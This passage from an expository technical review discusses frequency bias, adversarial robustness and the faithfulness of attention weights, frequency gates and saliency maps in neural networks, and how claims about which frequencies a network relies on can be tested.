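Accuracy on corrupted images is more informative because it could move in either direction. Steering one-step adversarial training towards low frequencies raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 69.40% to 76.59%, but lowered it from 63.00% to 56.60% on images with artificial fog, which is mostly a low-frequency corruption. So neither low nor high frequencies are best for every kind of corruption.

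### The width of the band

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked how wide a range of frequencies people and networks use, and whether that width is related to robustness. They reduced greyscale ImageNet photographs to 20% of their contrast and added noise in one octave at a time. For each octave, they found the noise strength that lowered accuracy to 50% in a choice between 16 categories. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to these thresholds to estimate the width, centre and peak noise sensitivity of the observer's frequency band.

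The 14 human participants had a band one octave wide, roughly from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Psychologists had earlier found a similarly narrow band for reading letters. The bands of the 76 networks were typically two to four times as wide, ranging from 2.30 octaves in a vision transformer to 5.98 in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies above or below the human band can therefore mislead a network even though people hardly notice it.

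Among adversarially trained networks, the three properties of the band together explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems because there were at most ten networks, all versions of one ResNet-50 that differed in training budget. With ten networks, three unrelated properties would explain a third of the variance on average by chance. Adversarial training also widened the band, so the more robust networks were less like people in this respect. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust, and they leave the question of cause to future experiments.

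The widening may come partly from the test itself. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images, so their accuracy can be close to the 50% threshold before any noise is added, and even weak noise in any octave then pushes it below. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) corrected for this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. They used the whole ImageNet validation set with all 1,000 categories, and tested 48 networks that all had the ResNet-50 architecture, so differences in design could not affect the result.

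In this version of the test, adversarially trained networks clustered among those with the narrowest bands, and networks with wider bands tended to be less robust to attacks, which is the reverse of the earlier finding. Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation between the centre of the band and robustness. Their account of width is inconsistent, however, because they end their discussion of the band by stating that a narrow band goes with better generalisation except under attack. The claim that adversarial training widens the band therefore needs another test.

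Gavrikov and Keuper used a simpler measure of low-frequency bias on the same 48 networks. They divided accuracy on low-passed images by clean accuracy, averaged over four filter strengths. Networks that kept more of their accuracy tended to be more robust to PGD, but among the adversarially trained ones, robustness rose with low-frequency bias only up to a point and then fell. The most robust networks were all nearly unable to classify images from high frequencies alone, but so were some much less robust ones. Insensitivity to high frequencies therefore seems to be common in robust networks but not enough to guarantee robustness.

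### Testing the bands in brain-guided networks

In 2026, Shao and colleagues combined a correlational study with an intervention. They first examined ResNet-18 networks whose next-to-last layer had learned to match brain scans of people looking at photographs. Seven networks each matched a different region along the ventral stream, the brain's object-recognition pathway. Three control networks matched noise or scans for other images. Among the seven, networks matched to later regions were more robust.

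For each octave, Shao and colleagues correlated the change in a network's share of attack power with its gain in robustness, both relative to an unguided network. They used Spearman's coefficient, which considers only how the networks rank on each measure.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
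| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

The correlation of 0.98 in the human band comes from only ten networks, and most of their variation follows a single ordering, from early to late brain regions. Anything else that changes steadily along that ordering would also correlate with robustness. The bands are also not independent, because their shares of attack power add up to 100%, so a network that loses sensitivity in the top octave must show a larger share elsewhere. Shao and colleagues tested six bands, and the result for 7–14 cycles would not remain significant after a standard correction for six tests.

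They therefore trained new networks that favoured a chosen band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the phase of the chosen frequencies and scrambled the phase of the others, leaving all amplitudes as they were. The new phase of a component is

$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{j\phi} + (1-M)e^{j\phi_r}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the original phase, $\phi_r$ is a random one, and the mask $M$ runs from 1 (keep) to 0 (scramble). In the four-pixel row (7, 3, 3, 3), moving only the slow wave one place to the right gives (5, 5, 5, 1). The waves are as strong as before, but the bright pixel at the start has become a dark one at the end. A network can't learn much about an object from waves whose positions are random, so it has a reason to use the band that remains intact. Ordinary filtering only removes the other bands. When Shao and colleagues tried filtering instead, it shifted the networks'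 reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness.

The mask had four versions. One kept the human band, one kept frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, one copied the profile of Li and colleagues' blur, and one mixed blurs of several widths. On an image 224 pixels wide, Li and colleagues' blur passes half of a wave of 28 cycles, so it preserves part of the human band. Earlier gains from blurring could therefore have come from low frequencies or from the human band.

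Shao and colleagues trained five networks per condition on 50 ImageNet categories, each from different random starting weights, and attacked them on unaltered test images with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. Networks biased towards the human band were less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further. The attack spectra confirmed that training had shifted the networks towards the intended band. Networks biased towards low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Another group was trained on a mixture of images that kept either the human band or the lowest frequencies. Its attack spectra resembled those of the brain-guided networks, but it was less robust than the ordinary networks.

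The reverse experiment scrambled only one band at a time. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Both bands therefore contain something useful for robustness, but favouring the human band over the rest of the spectrum reduces it.

Reliance on low frequencies may contribute a little to the brain-guided networks' robustness, but much larger shifts towards low frequencies produced equal or smaller gains in other networks. Shao and colleagues trained these other networks with a recipe close to that of the brain-guided ones to make the comparison fair. Their low-frequency shifts were about two to four times as large as those in the guided networks. The network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks, and the one trained with mixed blur profiles matched a guided network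 whose own low-frequency shift was minimal.

Shao and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges its internal representations. If all views of a dog form a compact cluster that a flat boundary can separate from the cluster of cats, a small change to an image is less likely to carry it across the boundary. Low frequencies vary less than fine detail between views of the same object, so a network that learns such clusters would come to rely more on low frequencies as a by-product. In support, they cite their earlier findings that brain-guided networks have more compact and more easily separated clusters, and that training a network to reproduce only the coarse arrangement of the brain's responses gives a similar kind of benefit.

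The new experiments are consistent with this account but do not directly test whether compact clusters cause robustness. The frequency-biased networks' representations of 1,000 photographs were mostly no more similar to one participant's brain responses than ordinary networks' representations were. Only a strong bias with mixed blurs increased the similarity somewhat, and only for two earlier visual regions. These results show that frequency bias doesn't produce brain-like representations.

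Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that altered training images push a whole network towards one band, while neurons in the brain prefer many different frequencies. A bias built into individual units might have a different effect. The results are evidence against low-frequency reliance as the main source of robustness in brain-guided networks, but none of the networks was adversarially trained. Testing whether a similar shift contributes more in adversarially trained networks would require applying the same intervention to them.

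## Can attention weights be read as explanations?

Language model researchers debated this question in 2019, before any of the frequency gates described above appeared. The networks they debated give each word of a text a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and classify the text from the weighted sum of the vectors that represent the words. Many papers highlighted the heavily weighted words in a text and presented them as the reason for the network's answer.

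### The dispute over language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words mattered to a model's prediction. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Most of the tests used a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector also depends on the words around it.

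They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, τ was about 0.65 on both.

They then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", but the predicted score stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. In many texts, a search found weights nearly as different from the originals as the distance measure allows, while the output changed by no more than 0.01. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words almost determine the diagnosis, and changing the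 weights did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever earlier layers had done to the words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. In networks that attend to whole sentences, it changed for only about 9–14% of documents, depending on the dataset. The network may still have used the sentence whose weight was removed, because several sentences may each be enough on their own, like the two bands of Classifier A.

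They therefore removed items one after another until the prediction changed. In every network with an encoder, documents where ranking by gradient required fewer removals outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient often gave a slightly better ranking than the gradient alone. In networks without an encoder, where each vector represents a single word, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

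Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, which a two-way classifier reduces to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not the only possible one, so finding a second set of weights doesn't refute the first.

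They proposed four tests. In one, they trained the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. This barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, on news topics (from 0.964 to 0.960), but lowered it from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. If a network does equally well with equal weights, the learned weights can't explain much. In another test, they trained the same network from eight random starting points. For notes of patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely between runs, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights there are less remarkable.

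In the first of the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDb, the two networks' weights differed by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69, while their outputs differed by only 0.014. Even a single network that has to produce the weights for every text can therefore use different weights and make nearly the same predictions. In the second test, they copied weights from several sources into a simple classifier that sees one word at a time, and recorded its F1 score.

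| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The imitating network's weights were poor guides on three of the four datasets. Alternative weights are also harder to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

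Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what determined the output. They think attention can provide plausible explanations, but they advise caution to anyone who expects it to provide the one true, faithful explanation.

### Attention in vision models

Vision transformers compute attention weights between image patches in every layer. Attention rollout, a common way to combine them into a single map, multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that rollout has an empirical motivation but no theoretical justification.

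Recent tests mostly find that rollout contains useful information but is not the best map available. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the patches of ImageNet pictures one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse. A good map makes the network fail quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Rollout scored 0.27 on the difference between the two, where higher is better, and three other methods scored between 0.34 and 0.38. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that rollout beat Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks, on the same small transformer. In that study, the last layer's attention alone scored clearly worse than full rollout (0.367 against 0.211, where lower is better).

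Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that attention is a useful signal once filtered. Their method keeps only unusually strong weights. On photographs of Mexican buildings, it improved a removal score from 0.345 for rollout to 0.323 (lower is better). Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients for the predicted class improved the score further, to 0.282. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between images, which is about 0.15 to 0.18.

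Other papers are more cautious. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative, partly because a few outlier patches dominate them in several modern transformers. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) acknowledges that the weights don't directly determine the output, and uses them as one input to Shapley values and other explanations. None of this work supports reading the raw weights as a measure of how much each patch contributed.

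### From words to frequency bands

Frequency gates share some of these problems. Suppose a network takes a weighted average of three bands that contribute 4, 2 and 0. The weights (½, 0, ½) and (0, 1, 0) both give 2, although they use no band in common. With only two bands, contributing 4 and 0, only equal weights give 2. FPCM divides its weight between two bands, which seems to leave less freedom. But it does so separately in every channel, and later layers combine the channels, so many different sets of gates could still lead to the same answer.

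The equal-weights test applies directly here, and Bu and colleagues effectively ran it when they fixed FPCM's gate at its neutral value, which lowered robust accuracy by less than one point. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, gates that make so little difference are a poor basis for an explanation. In TaFD, nearly all images under one attack passed through masks meant for another attack with no loss of robust accuracy, which resembles Jain and Wallace's result.

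Copying the weights into a simpler classifier is a weaker test for FPCM's gates than for attention weights. A simple classifier can't undo attention weights, because they change from text to text. FPCM's gates hardly change between images, so a classifier trained on the gated features could divide out the nearly constant weight on each band and do well whatever the gates were.

Serrano and Smith's finding about encoders matters most for gates deep inside a network. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), which has a mean of ½ and a fast wave of amplitude ½. If a gate then removes the fast wave, the row becomes (½, ½, ½, ½). A row without the original wave would have stayed at zero, so later layers can still detect the wave from the mean. A network can therefore rely strongly on high frequencies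 in the image even when a high-frequency gate inside it is closed. Xu and colleagues' gates avoid this problem because they act on the input, much as attention does in a network without an encoder.

Like rollout, a gate gives no separate value for each category. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, FPCM computes the same gates whether one wants to explain a high "cat" score or a high "dog" score.

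### The gate and the weight behind it

A gate's value has no fixed meaning even in a network with no ReLU and no choice between bands. Suppose the fast wave has amplitude $a$, the gate multiplies it by $g$, and the next layer multiplies the result by $w$. The output receives

$$w\,g\,a.$$

A gate of 0.2 followed by a weight of 5 contributes $5 \times 0.2 \times a = a$, the same as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1. The two networks give the same output for every image, attacked or not, so they rely on the fast wave equally. Multiplying the gate by any positive number $c$ and dividing the later weight by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. In statistical terms, the gate is not identified, because the network's behaviour fixes only the product $wg$.

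This makes it unsafe to compare the gates of a natural and a robust model without their later layers, as two invented pairs show.

| Pair | Model | Gate | Later weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Robust | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Natural | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Robust | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Judging by the gates, adversarial training cut the use of the fast wave by four fifths in the first pair, but the two models use it equally. In the second pair, the natural model is eight times as sensitive to the wave as the adversarially trained one, although the gates suggest no difference.

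A weight several layers later can also compensate if the band has its own channel, because ReLU preserves positive factors, with $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Exact compensation is harder in FPCM because it adds its two bands back together. The following convolution would have to amplify one band relative to the other, which a small kernel can do only approximately.

Training can also favour one pair of values over another with the same product. If it penalizes $g^2 + w^2$, the penalty is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and 25.04 for the pair (0.2, 5). The smallest penalty for a positive product $p$ occurs at $g = w = \sqrt{p}$, so a larger gate would mean greater reliance. This holds only if the gate can take any positive value and has the same penalty as the later weight. The gates described earlier have restricted ranges or penalties of their own.

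Attention weights have the same weakness, because a small weight on a long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for vector length among the repairs proposed after Jain and Wallace's critique. Serrano and Smith's product of weight and gradient also takes the later layers into account. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to the gate is $wa$, which is $5a$ in one network and $a$ in the other. Multiplying by the gate gives $a$ in both, as it should for two networks that behave identically. Scores computed from outside the network are always the same for two such networks, since they depend only on inputs and outputs.

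### What the network takes from a band

Even the product of gate and later weight doesn't show which information in a band the network uses. Two classifiers could have the same gates, with full weight on the fast wave, but one could use only the wave's amplitude while the other also uses its phase. The amplitude-only classifier detects stripes and responds equally to (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The other detects whether the first pixel is brighter than the second, so it gives opposite outputs for these two rows.

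The effect of one band can also depend on another. In the phase-scrambling example, moving one of the two waves in the row (7, 3, 3, 3) turns its bright spot into a dark one. A bright-spot detector therefore needs both waves in the right positions relative to each other, and a sharp-edge detector needs the same of many more waves. Separate weights for each band can't express that requirement, even if they correctly show that the detector uses both bands.

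### Why robust models have cleaner gradient maps

A second argument for reading explanations from robust models is based on their gradient maps, also called saliency maps, which show how strongly the predicted class's score responds to a small change in each pixel. These maps often look like noise in natural models but tend to show the object's outlines in robust ones, and many researchers have concluded from this that robust models are easier to interpret.

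Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance between an image $x$ and the gradient map $\nabla\Psi(x)$ of its class score. They call it alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and the map. For a linear classifier of two categories with no constant term, alignment equals the size of the smallest $\ell_2$ change that alters the decision. In this case, a more robust decision must come with a map that resembles the image more closely.

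Alignment is also related to frequency. For the row (7, 3, 3, 3), a classifier that weights all four pixels equally has an alignment of 16/2 = 8. A classifier with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), which responds only to the fast wave, has an alignment of 4/2 = 2. Pictures are strongest at low frequencies, so a gradient map that shifts towards low frequencies will tend to resemble them more. Some of the cleaner look of robust models' maps may therefore come from the low-frequency shift.

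The measure depends on how one represents the image, as Etmann and colleagues point out. Subtracting 4 from every pixel gives (3, −1, −1, −1), and adding 16 to the first classifier's output keeps its decisions the same. The first classifier's alignment is now 0 and the second's is still 2, so their order has reversed although neither classifier behaves differently.

Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by penalizing large gradients during training instead of using adversarial training. Among their ImageNet networks, median alignment rose with median robustness. Within any one of these networks, however, alignment and robustness showed no visible correlation across individual images, so a clean map of a particular photograph is no sign that the network's answer for it is robust. On MNIST, where the networks behave more like linear classifiers, the correlation was strong.

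The best defence of robust models' maps comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They divide small changes to a picture into those that lead to another realistic picture and those that don't, such as scattered noise. Researchers call the set of realistic pictures the data manifold, so the second kind of change is "off-manifold". For very small random noise $u$ with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, their first theorem implies that

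$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The left side is the share of the output's response that comes from unrealistic changes, and the right side is the share of the gradient that points in unrealistic directions. So if a map contains little noise, the network responds relatively little to noise.

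Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks trained to different degrees of robustness. As robustness increased, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell first, while sensitivity to realistic changes stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity to realistic changes also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradient maps looked most natural at an intermediate level of robustness. The researchers judged this by comparing the maps with the output of a diffusion model, which indicates how to make an image more typical.

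Another experiment added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images and put noise on either the digit or the letter. The naturally trained network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the robust network. The robust network's maps also highlighted the digit. In this case, the clean map agrees with how the network responds to noise, and this agreement doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the map.

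Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge limits to the defence. They have no rigorous proof that robust training must produce off-manifold robustness. Their account of why the maps highlight objects also assumes that the background is unrelated to the label, an assumption that often fails in datasets with many varied categories. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that robust features are less closely linked to human perception in data other than images, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

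### High-frequency noise from the architecture

Some of the noise in a natural model's map comes from the model's architecture rather than from what it has learned. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the high-frequency content of gradient maps to layers that shrink the feature maps, especially max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

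We can see the effect in the row (5, 4, 6, 3). Max-pooling over pairs keeps 5 and 6, and only those two pixels affect the sum of the outputs, so the gradient of that sum is (1, 0, 1, 0), which contains a fast wave of amplitude ½. Average-pooling gives the gradient (½, ½, ½, ½), which has no such wave. Muzellec and colleagues found a similar jump in high-frequency content at the pooling layers of an untrained ResNet-50, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. High frequencies in a gradient map are therefore not by themselves evidence that training taught the network to use high frequencies in images.

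The gradient in the example is correct for very small changes but misleading for larger ones. Adding the wave (−1, 1, −1, 1) gives (4, 5, 5, 4), and the total after max-pooling falls from 11 to 10, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 2. Whether this fast wave counts as an artefact depends on the size of the change one wants to explain.

Muzellec and colleagues removed high frequencies from the gradient, using a separate cut-off for each network and type of map. The filtered gradient predicted how the output responds to a change almost as accurately as the original. In tests on a ResNet-50 that remove or restore pixels, filtering raised the score of plain gradient maps from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, from 0.23 to 0.37. Two other averaging methods did not improve. Muzellec and colleagues had chosen the cut-offs to maximize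 this same score on different images. A second test, which compares a map with the effect of removing random groups of pixels, showed almost no improvement, and Muzellec and colleagues think that test favours maps with more high-frequency content.

The filter changes only the map, not the network, so one network can have both a noisy map and a clean one. A natural and a robust model with the same architecture have the same pooling layers, so the difference between their maps is more informative than either map alone. This difference is still not purely an effect of training, because training can change how strongly the gradient passes through those layers.

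### Sensible maps and faithful maps

If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, an accurate map of what it uses will highlight the grass, even though a map highlighting the cow would look more sensible. Similarly, a linear classifier with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has the same striped gradient map for every picture, which looks like noise but describes the classifier completely. A naturally trained model's noisy map may also accurately show its sensitivity to small, rapid changes across the image.

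Comparisons of natural and robust models reflect this difference. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. Adding random noise to the image also changed the robust model's maps less. But a score that divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. This may be partly because a robust network's output changes less.

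They then added a blur inside the robust network, which made its maps more stable. In a study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. Such ratings measure whether a map makes sense to people, who can't tell from it what the network computed.

Tests that remove pixels come closer to measuring faithfulness, and robust models don't consistently score better on them. In *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of networks for vehicles, plain gradient maps were least faithful for the adversarially trained models. Adversarial training did improve the faithfulness of SmoothGrad maps, but pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights, improved it more.

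## How can a reading of frequency weights be tested?

Suppose a paper compares an adversarially robust network with a naturally trained one, both with frequency gates. In the robust network, the low-frequency gate averages 0.8 and the high-frequency gate 0.2. In the natural network, both averages are close to 0.5. The paper concludes that the robust network relies on low frequencies and the natural one does not. That conclusion is about how the networks reach their answers, but the evidence for it is four average gate values.

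Testing the claim requires a definition of reliance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, including how far the output falls when the top-ranked features are removed and how far it falls when only those features remain. In the earlier toy case, Classifier A's low band was almost sufficient on its own, yet removing it lowered the output only slightly. A tester should therefore choose the cut-off, the measure and the type of image (clean or attacked) in advance, because otherwise almost any result can count as support.

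### Matched twins

Matched twins have the same architecture, training images and gate, and differ only in whether training used attacked images. If natural networks trained from different starting weights differ from one another as much as from the robust ones, the comparison doesn't support the claim.

The number of training runs limits how strong the evidence can be. If adversarial training had no effect on the gates, then with three networks of each kind, the robust ones would by chance have the three highest low-frequency gates in one comparison out of 20. With five of each kind, the number that Shao and colleagues trained per condition, the robust ones would have the five highest in one comparison out of 252.

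The robust twin's gates could also differ from the natural twin's because the robust twin is less accurate. To check this, one can stop training a natural network when it reaches the robust twin's clean accuracy, which gives a control like Zhang and Zhu's underfit network. If the control's gates resemble the robust twin's, the difference may come from low accuracy. If a paper doesn't report clean accuracy, readers can't rule out this explanation.

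### Randomised weights and labels

If a saliency map stays the same when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones, it can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of an ImageNet network block by block, starting at the output, and after each of 17 steps they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

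Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map throughout. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the signs of the scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. This method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is random.

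Frequency scores that multiply a component's amplitude by the network's sensitivity can also show a preference that the network doesn't have. In the row (7, 3, 3, 3), the slow wave has amplitude 2 and the fast wave 1, so a random network equally sensitive to both would give them scores of 2 and 1 and appear to prefer low frequencies. If the robust twin's map looks much the same after its weights are randomised, the map is evidence about the photographs or the architecture and doesn't support the claim. The band scores of Luo and colleagues passed a similar check, because networks with random weights gave evenly spread scores.

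A gate read directly from the network fails this test because it doesn't depend on the layers after it. FPCM, for instance, computes its gate from the features that reach the module, so randomising every later layer reduces the network's answers to guesses but leaves the gate unchanged. The product of the gate and its gradient would change, since the gradient depends on the later layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If twins trained on shuffled labels show the same difference in frequency weights as twins trained on the true labels, the difference has little to do with recognising objects.

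Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map is right, because a wrong map can also change when the weights do. A stronger test uses a network when we already know what it relies on. Liu and colleagues gave each class in an artificial dataset its own signal, added noise, and checked whether their method gave the right signal the highest score. It did in more than 90% of cases until the noise became very strong. For images, the network that Huang and colleagues trained only on low-passed CIFAR-10 pictures could be used in the same way. Higher frequencies added almost nothing to its accuracy on clean images, so any procedure that attributes its clean accuracy to them must be wrong.

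### Replaced gates

If the gates explain the difference between the robust network and its natural twin, changing the gates should change how the networks behave. Setting every gate in the robust network to the average gate value tests whether the differences between gates matter. Shuffling the gates among channels keeps their values but breaks their link to particular features. Replacing the robust network's gates with the natural twin's tests whether its behaviour depends on its own gates.

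The gates are poor evidence for the claim if these replacements hardly affect accuracy on clean, attacked and filtered images. Bu and colleagues' fixed neutral gates came close to this result, lowering robust accuracy by less than one point. The robust network might still rely on low frequencies, but showing that would require other evidence.

A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. In the earlier invented pair, both networks relied equally on the fast wave. The natural network had a gate of 1, and the robust one had a gate of 0.2 followed by a weight of 5. Inserting the natural gate into the robust network gives $1 \times 5 = 5$, so it responds to the fast wave five times as strongly as either network did originally. Its accuracy may collapse only because the new gate doesn't fit the old weights.

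There are two ways to separate these explanations. One is to change the gates at random by the same amount and see whether the twin's gates lower accuracy more than the random change does. The other is to hold the new gates fixed and retrain the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the network can work equally well with either set of gates. But retraining produces a different network, so a tester should report the results before and after it.

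### Removing bands in order of weight

A removal test deletes bands one at a time in descending order of weight and records accuracy after each step. If the weights are right, accuracy should fall faster than it does when the test deletes bands in random order. The table below gives invented accuracies for both twins, which classify images into ten categories, for every combination of three bands.

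| Bands left in the image | Natural (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 82 |
| Middle and high | 80 | 78 |
| Low and high | 75 | 30 |
| Low and middle | 50 | 78 |
| Low only | 20 | 16 |
| Middle only | 30 | 68 |
| High only | 45 | 21 |

Suppose the natural network's map gives the high band a weight of 0.5, the middle band 0.3 and the low band 0.2. Removing the high band lowers accuracy to 50%, and removing the middle band as well lowers it to 20%, for an average of 35%. Across all possible orders, accuracy averages 68.3% after one removal and 31.7% after two, for an overall average of 50%. The map passes the test because removing bands in its order gives an average accuracy 15 points lower than removing them in random order.

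The robust network's map gives the low band 0.6, the middle band 0.3 and the high band 0.1. Removing the low band lowers accuracy only from 82% to 78%, and removing the middle band too lowers it to 21%, so accuracy averages 49.5% over the two steps. When bands are removed in random order, accuracy averages 62% after the first step and 35% after the second, or 48.5% overall. The map fails the test because removing bands in its order lowers accuracy slightly less than removing them in random order. The robust network depends mostly on the middle band, and the low band is neither necessary nor sufficient. The first half of the claim is therefore false by either definition of reliance, although a comparison of the two maps alone would have supported it.

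A frequency map should beat both a random order and an order based on energy, because random order is easy to beat when the bands contain different amounts of energy. In Liu and colleagues' removal test, ranking components by energy alone, which uses no information about the network, did almost as well as their own method.

The random removals should have the same shape as the map's removals. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) trained networks on bird photographs with half the pixels missing. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. A test that removes whole rings of the spectrum should likewise use other whole rings as its control, not scattered components.

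### How filtered images mislead

The natural network passes the invented test largely because its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% when the high band is removed. Part of that fall may occur only because blurred pictures are unfamiliar to the network, an effect that can be large in real networks. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified only 27.45% of images correctly after a low-pass filter kept a quarter of the components. A network trained on such filtered images lost only about 3% on the original pictures, so the filtered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

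Filters also leave visible marks. The row of 16 bright pixels (1) and 16 dark ones (0) from the discussion of edges contains eight waves. A sharp low-pass filter that keeps only the mean and the first two waves leaves ripples on both sides of the border. The bright side varies between 0.63 and 1.09, and the dark side falls as low as −0.09. This effect, called ringing, looks like faint extra contours alongside the real ones in a photograph. A network could respond to these contours even though the filter added nothing to the spectrum, so deleting waves is less clean than Liu and colleagues suggest.

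Clipping the filtered pixel values to the valid range from 0 to 1 creates new high frequencies, which the filter was supposed to remove. A filter with a smoother edge causes much less ringing, but it lets through part of the band under test. If a result changes when the edge is made smoother, ringing or leakage may be responsible.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training a new network on the altered images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures were replaced with the average colour, an existing ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.5%. New networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact ones. Most of the existing network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

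Another test of the method used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the answer. The ranking was the worst possible, with the 12 uninformative features first. When features were removed in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. The original model had probably used the uninformative features to cancel noise common to all 16, so its accuracy fell when they were removed.

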